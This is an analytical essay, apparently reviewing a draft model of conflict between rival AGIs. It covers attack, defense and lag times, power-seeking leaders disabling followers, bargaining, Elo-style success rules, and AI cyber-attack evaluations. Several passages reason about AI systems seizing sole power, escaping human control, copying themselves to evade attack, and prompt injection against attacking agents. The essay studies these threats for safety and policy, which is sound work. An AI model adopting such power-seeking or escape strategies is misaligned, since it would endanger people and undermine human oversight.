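| Lag, attack, defense | Unipolar | 0.70 |
| Lag, defense, attack | Unipolar | 0.20 |
| Defense, attack, lag | Unipolar | 0.01 |
| Defense, lag, attack | Unipolar | 0.01 |
| Attack, lag, defense | Depends on the exact times | 0.04 |
| Attack, defense, lag | Depends on the exact times | 0.04 |

The four orders that guarantee a unipolar outcome have a total probability of 0.92. The probability of a unipolar outcome is at least this high, because the leader may also win when attack takes longest. With an attack time of 10 days and a lag of 8 days, the leader wins if defense takes 3 days but loses if it takes 1.

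The figure of 0.92 illustrates the method and isn't a forecast. It depends almost entirely on the belief that the lag is likely to be the longest of the three times, since the two orders in which it is longest contribute 0.90. The person in the example thinks defense is faster than attack and still expects the follower to lose. If that person expected a lag of two days, an attack time of six and a defense time of three, the model would predict a multipolar outcome. The paper also treats the three times as random variables to get an exact probability instead of a lower bound.

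### Does defense take longer than attack?

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue provisionally that defense probably takes longer than attack and that the lag is probably longer than the attack time. For the first claim, they look at cybersecurity, since AI systems might fight largely by breaking into each other's computers. They draw on OD-scaling, in which small investments by both sides favor the attacker but larger ones may favor the defender. They reason that if offense has the advantage, investment improves attack times more than defense times, so defense takes longer.

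That last step doesn't follow, because how quickly two times change doesn't determine which is longer. Suppose investment cuts attack time from 100 days to 60 and defense time from 40 days to 35. Attack time has fallen by far more, but defense is still faster.

The example of the program with ten flaws is a better argument for the same conclusion. If each side finds one flaw a day and the attacker needs only one that the defender has missed, the attacker will probably have one after a day. The defender needs ten days to find all ten flaws and stop every attack.

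OD-scaling doesn't help the defender in this race. If both sides search ten times as fast, the attacker needs a tenth of a day and the defender a whole day, so the attacker still finishes first. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's analysis, the defender benefits once both sides have found most of the flaws, but in the Lag-Attack-Defense model the attacker attacks before then.

The follower benefits from work its developers do in advance. The paper calls this a defense head start and suggests using AI to find and patch flaws automatically. But if the lag is longer than the attack time, reducing the defense time to zero isn't enough, because the attack arrives before the follower finishes takeoff. The developers' defenses would already have to be working when the attack arrives, which amounts to a negative defense time.

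The argument from ten flaws assumes that one flaw is enough to disable a rival for good. But an AI system could copy itself to computers in several countries. Making a copy might take an hour, while an attacker might need weeks to find every copy. Defense probably takes longer than attack if the defender has to repair every flaw, but I doubt it does if the defender only has to keep one copy running somewhere.

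According to the draft, lag time depends on the number of AGI projects, since more projects leave smaller gaps between them, and on whether capabilities grow smoothly or in jumps, since one unexpected breakthrough could put a project far ahead. Millidge (2026), in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, considers a multipolar future more likely, partly because the leading developers are close together. He also argues that extra intelligence brings diminishing returns and that hardware can't grow quickly enough for one system to pull away. In the model, short lags favor the follower but save it only if defense is faster than attack.

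### Eight assumptions

The simplest version of the model makes eight assumptions:

| Assumption | What it means |
|---|---|
| Fixed roles | Only the leader can attack, and only the follower can defend |
| Automatic behavior | Each system attacks or defends as soon as it can |
| Positional awareness | Each system knows whether it is ahead |
| Two agents | No other AGI exists |
| Deterministic outcomes | An attack succeeds exactly when the target has no completed defense |
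| One round | The systems act only once |
| Private deliberation | Neither system knows what the other has chosen |
| No bargaining | The systems can't avoid conflict by making a deal |

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein relax the first four in later versions and only sketch what would happen without the others.

### When the leader can choose not to attack

Without automatic behavior, each system chooses the action with the highest expected utility. Let W be the leader's utility if it attacks and wins, F its utility if it attacks and fails, and N its utility if it doesn't attack. If p is its probability of winning, it attacks when

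pW + (1 − p)F > N

The leader can win because its attack is fast enough or because the follower never mounts a defense, and p includes both possibilities.

According to the paper, W is likely to be much higher than N, because a surviving rival could interfere with the leader's plans or overtake it and attack later. F is likely to be lower than N, since a failed attack wastes resources and could lead to retaliation or a loss of trade. With p = 0.92, the leader attacks unless it would lose more than 11.5 times as much from failure as it would gain from victory. If W is 100 and N is 60, victory gains 40, so F would have to be below −400 to deter an attack. If the leader would lose nothing by failing, it attacks however small its chance of success.

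The follower almost always defends. An attack destroys it whether it has no defense or an unfinished one, so trying to build a defense can only improve its chances of surviving. This assumes that defense takes very few resources. If it took many, a follower with almost no chance of finishing in time might prefer to use its last weeks for other goals.

According to the paper, changing AI systems' beliefs and values may be easier than changing the three times. Developers could build systems that care little about the distant future, which would gain less from ruling it alone. They could make systems less certain about their rivals' abilities, which would make victory seem less assured. Systems that depended on trading with one another would also lose more if they failed.

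The expected-utility version still assumes that the systems seek power, because the draft's definition of an AGI includes seeking power. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, review the argument that advanced systems are likely to seek power in dangerous ways. That argument depends on certain assumptions. If they fail, the leader might have no reason to attack even when it is sure to win. All the probabilities above are therefore conditional on at least one power-seeking AGI existing.

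Expectations can also matter more than they do in the draft. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) models a game between an AGI and human authorities with two equilibria: either both sides attack because each expects the other to, or neither attacks. Peace can last because neither side gains by attacking a peaceful opponent. In the Lag-Attack-Defense model, attacking a peaceful opponent is the best option, since a rival that pursues other goals has no defense. Whether the leader would attack at all depends on which of these assumptions is right.

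### When either system can attack or defend

Without fixed roles, the follower can also attack. It wins against a leader who is building a defense if

LT + AT < DT

This requires a defense time of more than 66 days if the lag is 60 days and the attack time is 6 days. The follower can't win a race between two attacks, because the leader strikes first.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein conclude that letting each side choose its role changes little. They think a failed attack would leave the leader about as well off as a successful defense, so the leader still prefers to attack. The follower rarely attacks, since it would have no defense if the leader struck first.

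The conclusion about the leader depends on retaliation being mild. A leader that expected a failed attack to start a long war might choose to defend itself instead. The paper's proposal to make failure worse for the attacker could have this effect, so roles may matter more than the paper suggests.

### Not knowing who is ahead

One argument is that a system unsure of its position is less likely to attack, because it may be behind, which lowers its chance of winning, and a rival may be about to strike, which increases its need for a defense.

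The strength of this effect depends on the lag. Suppose a system values victory at 100, survival alongside its rival at 60 and destruction at 0, and thinks it's equally likely to be the leader or the follower. The table gives its expected utility.

| Times in months | Choice | If the rival attacks | If the rival defends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lag 6, attack 2, defense 1 | Attack | 50 | 80 |
| | Defend | 30 | 60 |
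| Lag 1, attack 3, defense 1 | Attack | 50 | 60 |
| | Defend | 60 | 60 |

With the longer lag, attacking is better whatever the rival does. A defense would save the system only if it happened to be the leader, because a follower couldn't finish one in time. With the shorter lag, a defense works from either position, so the system has good reason to choose it. A system that knew it was ahead would do at least as well by attacking as by defending with either lag.

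In this example, uncertainty about position therefore deters attacks only when the follower could have defended itself anyway. It might still prevent a war that a careless follower would have lost. But it doesn't protect a follower that is months behind, and that is when the model predicts that one system will end up alone.

### More than two systems

With several rivals, the leader has to defeat all of them to end up alone. Its chances against them wouldn't be independent. If every rival needs the same attack and defense times, a leader fast enough to beat the closest follower will also beat the others, because they started later. If the chances were independent, a 0.92 chance against each of five rivals would give a 0.66 chance of defeating them all.

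Extra rivals can also help by shortening the lag, dividing the attacker's resources and joining in punishing a failed attack. They give each system more potential attackers, and so a stronger reason to defend itself. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein add that rivals with different designs have different weaknesses, so the leader has to plan a separate attack on each.

They don't conclude that humanity should encourage more AGI projects. More projects would make it harder to agree never to build power-seeking AGIs, or to find and disable such systems before they escaped human control. If their designs varied widely, developers might also be unable to use one method to align all the AGIs (give them goals that fit human values).

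### Deals instead of attacks

Bargaining could spare both systems the losses of conflict. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein doubt that it would work because, as Fearon argued about wars between states, each side can hide its strength and neither can trust the other's promises. If the follower gave up some of its computing power in exchange for peace, the leader would still gain from attacking afterwards. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also expect the leader's chance of winning to stay the same or rise as both systems grow more capable, so concessions would only make a later attack more tempting.

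This expectation fits poorly with the rest of the model. If the leader's chances improve over time, it has reason to wait, but in the basic model it must hurry because a completed defense permanently ends its opportunity. The paper acknowledges that a leader with enough to gain from trade might keep its word, which would favor a multipolar outcome.

They think the Lag-Attack-Defense model suits conflict between AI systems better than conflict between AI and people, because humans have no takeoff or lag and a war to disempower humanity would look more like a conventional war than a cyberattack. Goldstein (2025) examines conflict between AI and people in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, published in *AI & Society*. He considers only AI systems with roughly human-level power, because bargaining models are of little use for understanding a conflict in which one side is overwhelmingly stronger.

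In the later paper, Goldstein starts from the fact that most conflicts do not end in war, then looks for causes of war that are especially likely between AI and humanity. One is disagreement about who would win, since AI capabilities are hard to measure and a war with AI would have no precedent. Another is that AI systems could gain power quickly, which would soon make any deal worthless. The third is a lack of shared limits. Human armies can agree to spare each other's cities, but an AI system might have no cities of its own to protect.

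This analysis leads to almost the opposite advice about information. The draft proposes keeping AGIs uncertain about one another's abilities so that the leader will hesitate to attack. Goldstein later recommends measuring AI capabilities better so that AI systems and people can agree on the odds and settle. According to a note in the draft, the advice differs because information helps prevent war when the sides can make and keep deals. A policymaker would need to know whether AI systems can keep deals before deciding how much the systems should know about one another.

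### Could one attack settle the matter?

The model has only one round, and a successful attack removes the follower permanently. The paper's justification is that the first encounter between two AGIs may well decide whether one ends up alone. But an attack that destroyed every copy of a system might leave its developers with the data and computers to build another. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), a state might not be able to eliminate a rival's AI program. States might still risk nuclear war to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage.

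Governments could therefore enter a conflict that the model limits to two AI systems. IAPS lists nuclear deterrence among the reasons to doubt that a superintelligence would give its owner a decisive advantage. Even a superintelligence would struggle to disable all of a rival's nuclear weapons before the rival noticed, partly because the systems that control them can be isolated from outside networks. If the follower's home country responded to a cyberattack by bombing the leader's data centers, the leader could be destroyed despite winning the conflict as the model defines it.

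A more capable attacker may also lose. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* argues that even a perfect intelligence would lose a significant share of the time in war, and would suffer losses even when it won. Today's AI systems solve hard problems but fail unexpectedly at basic reasoning, so an early military AGI might have blind spots that its enemies could exploit.

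These objections concern wars between states. Two AI systems might instead fight entirely inside computer networks, where one well-planned attack could do more. A superintelligence might also protect itself against retaliation by hiding copies of itself where its enemies couldn't reach them. That would make attacking safer for the leader, but a follower that could do the same would be much harder to eliminate.

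### Would people be safer with several survivors?

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively prefer a multipolar outcome. Suppose each new AGI has a 10 percent chance of being aligned. If only one system survives, there is a 90 percent chance that humanity faces an unfriendly superintelligence. If many survive, about a tenth of them should be friendly, and these could speak up for people or join coalitions on their behalf, as small states do in international politics.

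How much this helps depends on how many friendly systems people need. The table gives the chances when ten systems survive and whether each one is aligned is independent of the others.

| Friendly systems needed out of ten | Chance of having at least that many |
|---|---|
| 1 | 65% |
| 2 | 26% |
| 3 | 7% |

If people need three friendly systems out of ten, they are slightly worse off than with a single survivor, which has a 10 percent chance of being friendly. In a very large population, close to 10 percent of the systems will be friendly, so people are almost certainly safe if they need a smaller share than that and almost certainly unsafe if they need a larger one. The draft refers to a "critical mass" of aligned systems but doesn't estimate its size.

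It is also doubtful that each system's alignment is independent of the others'. One reader of the draft objected that a mix of friendly and unfriendly AGIs is unlikely, because developers will probably either know how to align AGIs or not. If all ten systems are aligned or misaligned together, the chance of having any friendly ones falls from 65 percent to 10 percent, and having several survivors offers no protection. The reader also asked why a developer careless enough to build an unfriendly AGI would adopt the safeguards that the draft recommends.

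The authors themselves worry most about a long war among the survivors, in which people could die as bystanders even if many of the systems were friendly. They accept that if such wars are likely enough, people might be safer taking a single gamble on one system. In that case, they advise readers to reverse every recommendation in the draft.

Peace among the surviving AI systems might not help people either. Systems that could make unbreakable agreements might divide the world according to their strength and then act as one. If few of the strong systems were friendly to people, the agreement might leave people with very little.

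## Should the rule for AI conflict be deterministic or probabilistic?

Under Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's timing rule, the attack, defense and lag times determine the outcome. Their 0.92 probability of a unipolar outcome reflects only uncertainty about those times.

A probability of winning can come from chance or from ignorance, and the result of a single conflict can't show which. Suppose two AI systems could fight the same conflict a thousand times with exactly the same inputs. If the leader won 750 times, the outcome would depend on chance. If the same system won every time, chance would play no part, but a forecaster who couldn't tell beforehand which system would win might still give the leader a 0.75 chance.

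Better information removes ignorance but not chance. The distinction isn't always clear, since even a storm on a battlefield has causes that someone could in principle have measured. In practice, a model should treat a fact as an unknown input if either side could learn it before deciding to fight. For example, a spy might report how far the follower has got with its defense. The model can treat as chance anything that nobody can find out in advance, such as whether a tired guard will notice a particular alarm.

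In *All-pay war* (Hodler and Yektas, 2012), the country with the stronger military always wins. The outcome is uncertain only because each country knows what resources its rival has on average, but not the actual amount. Before anyone knows the actual amounts, the country that gives up relatively less production for its military strength is more likely to win, unless its military potential is much lower than its rival's. An outsider who saw only the results of such wars might think luck had decided them.

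### The timing rule with uncertain times

The leader wins if the attack time is less than the lag time plus the defense time. In one of Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's examples, each time is normally distributed. Attack averages 30 days, lag 15 and defense 3, with standard deviations of 3, 3 and 1. They put the chance of a unipolar outcome at about 0.003.

To derive this, let X be the time the leader has to spare:

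X = LT + DT − AT

The leader wins when X is above zero. The average of X is 15 + 3 − 30 = −12, so on average the attack comes 12 days too late. If the three times are independent, their variances add up, including the variance of the time that is subtracted. The variance of X is therefore 3² + 3² + 1² = 19, and its standard deviation is about 4.36. Then

P(unipolar) = Φ(−12 / 4.36) = Φ(−2.75) ≈ 0.003

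where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z. The leader wins only if the times turn out 2.75 standard deviations better for it than expected.

This is a difference-form function in time, so if attack and defense both took ten days longer, the result would still be 0.003. Jia and Skaperdas give the same formula for two armies whose luck follows a normal distribution, with the gap in military capacity in place of the gap in days. But the randomness here comes from the forecaster's error rather than the armies' luck.

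The result depends heavily on how large that error is. A standard deviation of 3 around an average of 30 means being about 95 percent sure that an attack would take between 24 and 36 days. Nobody can be that sure about AI systems that don't exist yet. The table holds the averages fixed and changes only the standard deviations.

| Standard deviations of lag, attack and defense | Chance of a unipolar outcome |
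|---|---|
| 3, 3, 1 | 0.003 |
| 6, 6, 2 | 0.08 |
| 9, 9, 3 | 0.18 |

Normal distributions also allow negative times. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein say this doesn't matter unless someone needs an extremely precise answer, which is fair for their own numbers. But in the last row, the defense time has a 16 percent chance of being negative, so a distribution that can't go below zero would be better.

Very small probabilities such as 0.003 also depend on the shape of the distribution. If X followed a logistic distribution with the same average and spread, the chance would be about 0.007. The attack and defense times may also be correlated, since faster computers would probably shorten both. A correlation of 0.8 would lower the chance to about 0.0007. The follower will probably survive in this example under any of these assumptions, but the third decimal place of the estimate isn't reliable.

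### Letting capability affect the odds

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also sketch a rule that includes chance from the start. Each system's capability, or the computing power it spends on the conflict, would grow from the beginning of its takeoff. An attack's chance of success would depend on the ratio or the difference between the two systems' capabilities when it is launched. They accept that the shape of takeoff, which made no difference under the timing rule, would matter again.

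They expect that the leader's chance of winning won't fall over time as long as capability grows at least linearly. This is true for the difference form but false for the ratio form. Suppose each system gains one unit of capability a day and the leader is 60 days ahead.

| Days since the leader began | Leader's capability | Follower's capability | Ratio form, m = 1 | Difference form, k = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
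| 90 | 90 | 30 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| 180 | 180 | 120 | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| 600 | 600 | 540 | 0.53 | 0.77 |

The leader has a reason to attack early under the ratio form, because its advantage shrinks every day, but it loses nothing by waiting under the difference form. If capability instead doubled every 30 days, the leader would always be four times as capable as the follower. Its chance of winning would stay at 0.80 under the ratio form and approach 1 under the difference form.

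With linear growth and the ratio form, a follower that buys time with concessions may end up nearly as strong as the leader. This weakens the argument that concessions would only make a later attack more tempting.

### Elo ratings

Chess players already use a probabilistic success rule. In the Elo system, each player has a rating, R, and the expected score of player A against player B is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B)/400))

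Equal players each expect 0.5. A player with a 100-point lead expects 0.64, and one with a 400-point lead expects 10/11, or about 0.91.

The Elo formula is the difference form when written in terms of ratings, because only the gap between them matters. It can also be written as the ratio form with m = 1. *Aggregating Elo Ratings* (Seven, 2026) converts each rating R into a strength of 10^(R/400), which makes A's expected score equal to A's strength divided by the two players' combined strength. A lead of 400 points means ten times the strength, and a lead of 800 means a hundred times.

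AI researchers use the same scale to compare models. *ArtifactArena* (2026), for example, plays artifacts built by AI models against one another to rate them. Predictions depend only on the differences between ratings, so the average can be set to any number. *ArtifactArena* sets it at 1000.

Elo counts a draw as half a win, which makes its scores ambiguous when applied to war. A score of 0.91 could mean that the stronger side wins 91 percent of the time and loses the rest, or that it wins 82 percent, draws 18 percent and never loses. If a draw between two AI systems means that both survive, the chance of a unipolar outcome led by the stronger system is 0.91 in the first case and 0.82 in the second.

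A more serious problem is that the ratings come from past results. *Rating of players by Laplace approximation and dynamic modeling* (2023) describes the usual procedure, in which a player's rating changes after each game by a constant times the difference between the actual and the expected score. If the constant is 20, a player with a 400-point lead gains about 2 points by winning and loses about 18 by losing. After many games, the ratings predict results well. Before the first war between advanced AI systems, there would be no war results to base ratings on, and ratings from programming tests or board games might not carry over.

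A single rating also can't represent opponents who are good at different things. Seven gives an example with three chess players and three formats of the game:

| Player | Format 1 | Format 2 | Format 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2800 | 2400 | 2000 |
| Y | 2400 | 2000 | 2800 |
| Z | 2000 | 2800 | 2400 |

If X, Y and Z choose the format at random, X has an expected score of 0.61 against Y, Y has 0.61 against Z, and Z has 0.61 against X. No single rating can put X above Y, Y above Z and Z above X. AI systems could form the same kind of circle if one was best at breaking into computers, another at deceiving people and a third at controlling robots. The outcome would then depend on the kind of conflict.

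### Many weak systems against one strong one

One informal model of whether many simple AI systems could beat a few advanced ones uses Elo ratings. The systems obey their owners, who use them to steal from each other. Each owner has assets worth a certain number of coins. In each turn, systems try to steal assets, and their ratings determine their chances of success. The model lowers the attacker's rating for assets that are harder to steal. Systems can cooperate by adding their ratings together. An owner with no assets left is out of the game.

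Suppose one owner has N simple systems that each steal one coin with probability p, and the other has one advanced system that steals C coins with probability q. On average, the simple systems steal Np coins per turn and the advanced system steals Cq. Either amount can be larger, so neither quantity nor quality has a general advantage in this model.

The two strategies still differ when the averages are equal. A hundred simple systems, each with a 0.1 chance of stealing one coin, steal 10 coins per turn on average, as does one advanced system with a 0.5 chance of stealing 20. If a rival would collapse after losing 20 coins in one turn, the advanced system has a 0.5 chance of causing this collapse, but the simple systems have a chance of only about 0.002. If the rival would collapse after losing 5, the simple systems' chance rises to about 0.98, while the advanced system's stays at 0.5. A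 few advanced systems are therefore better suited to a sudden decisive attack, while many simple ones are better suited to wearing an enemy down.

The model leaves out secrecy and the cost of running the systems. Secrecy would probably help the advanced system, which could set traps, although simple systems could still be useful as scouts. The simple systems' results are steady only if they succeed or fail independently. If they were copies of one program and all failed against the same defense, they would steal 100 coins in one turn out of ten and nothing in the others.

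Adding Elo ratings together is a mistake, because the chance of winning would then depend on where the scale starts, and it should not. Two systems rated 1500 add up to 3000, which gives them a 0.76 chance against a rival rated 2800. If every rating were 1000 points lower, the two systems would add up to 1000 against the rival's 1800, and their chance would be 0.01.

The ratio form suggests adding strengths instead. Two equal systems together would then be rated 120 points higher than one, and it would take about 1,800 systems rated 1500 to match one rated 2800. Even this may overstate the combined strength of the simple systems. They can divide up a search for software flaws, but a large group of weak chess players doesn't reach grandmaster level by voting on each move.

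### Attacks on several fronts

An AI system or a country may have to defend many things at once, such as data centers, power lines and software updates. If the attacker needs to succeed only once, good defenses can add up to a poor one. Suppose there are 20 fronts and the defense of each holds with probability 0.95. If the fronts are independent, they all hold with probability

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

so the attacker has a 64 percent chance of breaking through somewhere. To keep the whole defense at 0.95, each front would have to hold with a probability of about 0.997.

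Independence does most of the work in this calculation. In every row of the table, each front still holds with probability 0.95.

| How the fronts are related | Chance that all 20 hold |
|---|---|
| Exactly one always falls, because guarding the others leaves it exposed | 0 |
| Independent | 0.36 |
| 2 percent chance of a shared flaw that opens every front, otherwise independent | 0.53 |
| They all hold or all fall together | 0.95 |

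Which row is most accurate depends on where the 0.95 comes from. If the timing rule applies with the same times on every front, the attacker succeeds on all of them or on none, so the chance of winning all 20 is the same as the chance of winning one. If the 0.95 instead reflects independent chance events on each front, such as whether a site's staff notice an intruder, the figure of 0.36 is about right.

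AI defenses seem likely to share flaws. If copies of the same model guard all 20 data centers, a trick that fools one copy will probably fool the others. Because the defenses tend to hold or fail together, it is more likely that all 20 hold, but a breach is much worse because the attacker can use the same trick everywhere. Using different models would limit the damage but give the attacker more separate chances to get in.

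Defenders could test whether the fronts fail independently by staging mock attacks on all 20 many times. On average, one front should fall in each exercise. If the fronts are independent, five or more should fall in only about one exercise in 400. Long runs without a breach, interrupted by exercises in which most of the fronts fall, would be strong evidence of shared flaws.

The calculation also assumes that the attacker can try every front. If the defender detects and stops the attacker after three attempts, the chance of a breakthrough falls from 64 percent to 14 percent, again assuming independence. An attacker that can strike all the fronts at once avoids this limit.

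### When the weaker side should give in

Suppose two AI systems share 100 units of computing power equally. The winner of a war would take all 100. The loser would be destroyed, which each system counts as −100, and fighting would cost each of them 10. A system that wins with probability p then values war at

100p − 100(1 − p) − 10 = 200p − 110

A system prefers war to its current 50 units only if p is above 0.8. The table compares three cases. In the private case, each system knows only its own strength, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. One system has a strength of 95 and the other has 90.

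| Rule | Each side's estimate of its own chance | Value of war to stronger, weaker side | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic, strengths known | 1 and 0 | 90, −110 | Weaker side should give up at least 40 of its 50 units |
| Deterministic, strengths private | 0.95 and 0.90 | 80, 70 | No division of 100 units satisfies both |
| Ratio form, m = 1, stronger side known to have three times the strength | 0.75 and 0.25 | 40, −60 | Neither side attacks, and the equal division can last |

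When both sides' strengths are known and the rule is deterministic, the weaker side gains nothing by fighting and would rather give up everything than be destroyed. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, notes that standard bargaining models predict concessions of any size when both sides know the odds. He finds this hard to reconcile with 1939, when Britain became more certain of what Hitler wanted and less willing to give it to him. A state may refuse a deal that would be acceptable today because it expects the enemy to use the gains to demand more.

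When the strengths are private, both systems can expect to win even though one of them is certain to lose. But each could learn from the other's refusal to settle. If only systems with a strength above 80 refuse an equal division, the system with 90 should lower its estimated chance of winning to 0.5, and the system with 95 to 0.75. Both would then accept the division. However, a weak system might also refuse as a bluff, as in Fearon's account of war.

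Under the ratio form, the stronger side has a one in four chance of being destroyed, which deters it from attacking. At m = 2, its chance of winning would be 0.9 and war would be worth 70 to it, so it would attack unless it got a larger share. Whether the threat of defeat prevents war therefore depends on how much randomness the rule includes.

Ignorance deters in the same way, but less reliably. Suppose the rule is deterministic and neither system knows which of them would win, but both put the stronger-looking one's chance at 0.75. The stronger-looking system makes the same calculation as before and stays at peace. Now suppose it could find out who would win by spying. With probability 0.75, it would learn that it would win, so it would attack and get 90. Otherwise it would keep its 50, as long as its rival didn't attack. The average is 80, so the information is worth up to 30 to it. If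 chance decided the war, spying couldn't reveal the winner. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's proposal to keep AI systems unsure of their rivals' abilities would therefore work only against systems that are poor at spying, and a system that could disable a rival seems unlikely to be poor at spying.

The timing rule with uncertain inputs therefore seems the better starting point for forecasting a short conflict between AI systems. It shows which inputs someone would have to measure to change the forecast, while a value of m chosen by hand hides them. A model of a longer conflict also needs a random element for events that neither side could learn about beforehand.

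The example fixes the strengths and the cost of war in advance. *A Necessary and Sufficient Condition for Peace* instead models conflict as an all-pay auction with private information, because the cost of a war depends on how hard each side fights in response to the other. Ewerhart (2021), in *A Typology of Military Conflict Based on the Hirshleifer Contest*, lets both sides choose their forces under the difference form. The outcome depends on how much each side values the prize: neither side arms; the weaker side submits; the weaker side usually submits but sometimes attacks with a larger force than its opponent's; or both sides fight unpredictably.

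In Ewerhart's model, chance can prevent a conflict by making arming not worthwhile. If each unit of force costs 1, neither side arms when both value the prize at 4/k or less. This limit is 40 when k = 0.1 and 4 when k = 1, where chance matters much less. As the rule approaches a deterministic one, the limit falls to zero, and at least one side has a reason to arm over any prize.

### Replacing the fight with a simulation

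Researchers who study cooperation between AI systems have proposed replacing war with a simulation that both sides trust. If one side wins 75 percent of the simulated wars, the two sides agree to run the simulation once more and give the disputed prize to the winner of that run. Each side has the same chance of getting the prize as in a real war, but neither suffers the damage of fighting. In the example above, the stronger system would expect 75 units instead of the 40 it would expect from war, and the weaker one would expect 25 instead of −60.

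If the sides can divide the prize, they don't need to gamble on it. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* describes a settlement that divides it roughly in proportion to military strength, so a side with an 80 percent chance of winning would get about 80 percent of the prize. The simulation would still help them agree on the percentage. A random draw is more useful for something that only one side can have, such as control of a single AI system. Powell argues that even in these cases some agreement is better for both sides than war, and that the obstacle is getting them to honor it.

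Whether the loser has a reason to honor the result depends on the type of rule. Under the ratio form, the stronger system loses the draw one time in four. It then gets nothing if it accepts the result, but a real war is still worth 40 to it, so it attacks. Under a deterministic rule, an accurate simulation always has the same winner. The loser learns that it would also lose the real war, and getting nothing is better than the −110 it would get by fighting. The agreement therefore needs no outside enforcement as long as the loser can't become stronger.

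The program also needs accurate inputs, and each side has a reason to exaggerate its strength. Revealing the truth can also be dangerous, because an attacker that shows it knows about a flaw in its rival's software gives the rival a chance to repair it. The program would therefore have to keep each side's secrets from the other. AI systems and people could find it especially hard to agree on a program. Goldstein expects them to analyze information in very different ways, and people may not be able to tell how an AI system reached its estimate.

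AI systems might be able to keep promises in ways that states cannot. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* suggests tools that let others inspect an AI system and verify its commitments, and further training that changes the system's goals so that it keeps them. A stronger system that lost a random draw could then be unable to break the agreement, even though it would gain by fighting.

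## What would take the place of troop numbers?

Troop numbers work fairly well as an input because soldiers are easy to count, and twice as many soldiers usually provide roughly twice the force. AI systems have no comparable single measure of strength. The candidates are a system's computing power, the number of copies running, their speed, the capability of each copy, how early the system started, and the machines and money it controls. Some of these can replace others.

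### Computing power, copies and speed

Computing power comes closest to a headcount, because an AI system needs it for everything it does. But the system can use the same power to run many copies or to run fewer copies faster. Suppose that one copy at normal speed needs one unit of computing power. Then n copies at s times normal speed need about

C = n · s

units. With 1,000 units, a system could run 1,000 copies at normal speed or 100 copies at ten times that speed. A success function that took C, n and s as separate inputs would count the same resource more than once.

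Extra copies help most when the work divides easily. A thousand copies can search a thousand programs for flaws at the same time, but they can't speed up an attack in which each step depends on the one before. Faster copies help with both kinds of work, but they reduce only the time spent thinking. If an attack takes five days of thinking and one day of waiting for someone to log in, running ten times faster cuts the total from six days to 1.5, and no increase in speed can cut it below one day.

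Copies of an AI system are also much easier to replace than soldiers. An army needs months to train new soldiers, while an AI system can start another copy within minutes if it has a free computer. Lanchester's equations treat every loss as permanent, so they describe losses of computers better than losses of copies.

The main weakness of copies of an AI system is that they tend to fail together, because one defense can work against every copy. Ten copies with the same flaw may achieve no more than one, so it is hard to estimate a side's strength from its number of copies.

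### The capability of each copy

A large number of weak copies may achieve nothing. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) had AI agents attack simulated company networks containing hidden targets. Claude Opus 4.6, a leading model at the time, captured 67 of 164 targets across eight networks. A smaller model, alias2-mini, captured none. On another network, Opus 4.6 captured 14 of 27 targets both when it worked alone and when it could create more agents to help. These results come from very few runs, but they suggest that capability mattered more than the number of agents.

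Having many agents did not help a weak defender either. In one test, alias2-mini ran 66 agents in parallel to defend a network, and one of them locked the defender out of its own computer. The attacker took control of 11 machines, the same number as when nobody was defending.

More capable models also get more out of extra computing power. The UK government's AI Security Institute, AISI, and the testing company Irregular gave models larger budgets for hacking tasks. All the models did better, but the newer ones kept improving at budgets where older ones gained little. A success function could represent this by setting a system's strength to

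q · C^r

where q is the model's capability and r is how well it uses computing power. If r is 0.5, four times the computing power doubles the system's strength. If r is 0.8, it triples it. Capability and computing power then multiply each other, so neither can make up for a near-total lack of the other.

### Machines, money and captured systems

Money can buy computing power, but the amount a dollar buys varies greatly between models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that processing 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write) in a simulated attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The cheapest model also got less far into the network, so neither dollars nor tokens alone would measure its strength.

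The usefulness of money also depends on how long the conflict lasts. A system with money could rent computers within hours, but it would need years to build a chip factory. Control of power stations and factories might hardly matter in a two-day conflict, but in a two-year one, a system without that control would depend on people who could switch it off.

A captured computer can immediately run copies of the attacking AI, whereas an army can rarely make enemy soldiers fight for it. If each side starts with 100 computers and one side destroys 20 of the other's, the attacker leads by 100 to 80 and has a 0.56 chance of winning under the lottery rule. If it captures those 20 instead, it leads by 120 to 80 and its chance rises to 0.60.

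Something similar happened in one of Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues' tests. The defender changed its passwords but left the factory settings on its monitoring system. The attacker got into that system, found one of the new passwords in its records and used it to take over the network. A defender may also be able to turn an attacker's agents against it. *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (2024) proposes doing this with prompt injection, in which an AI agent mistakes text planted by someone else for an instruction. An attacker with many copies of one agent would be especially exposed, since the same text might work on all of them.

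### Attacks on undefended networks

AISI has published the best-known measurements of AI attacks. Its simulated company network, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines, and taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. Each attempt was limited to 100 million tokens, and AISI expected that a higher limit would have improved the results.

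A newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for the earlier version, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. With so few attempts, the difference could be luck. Three successes in 10 fit any true success rate from about 11 to 60 percent, and six fit any rate from about 31 to 83 percent. But the newer version also completed a second network that no model had completed before, so it probably was better.

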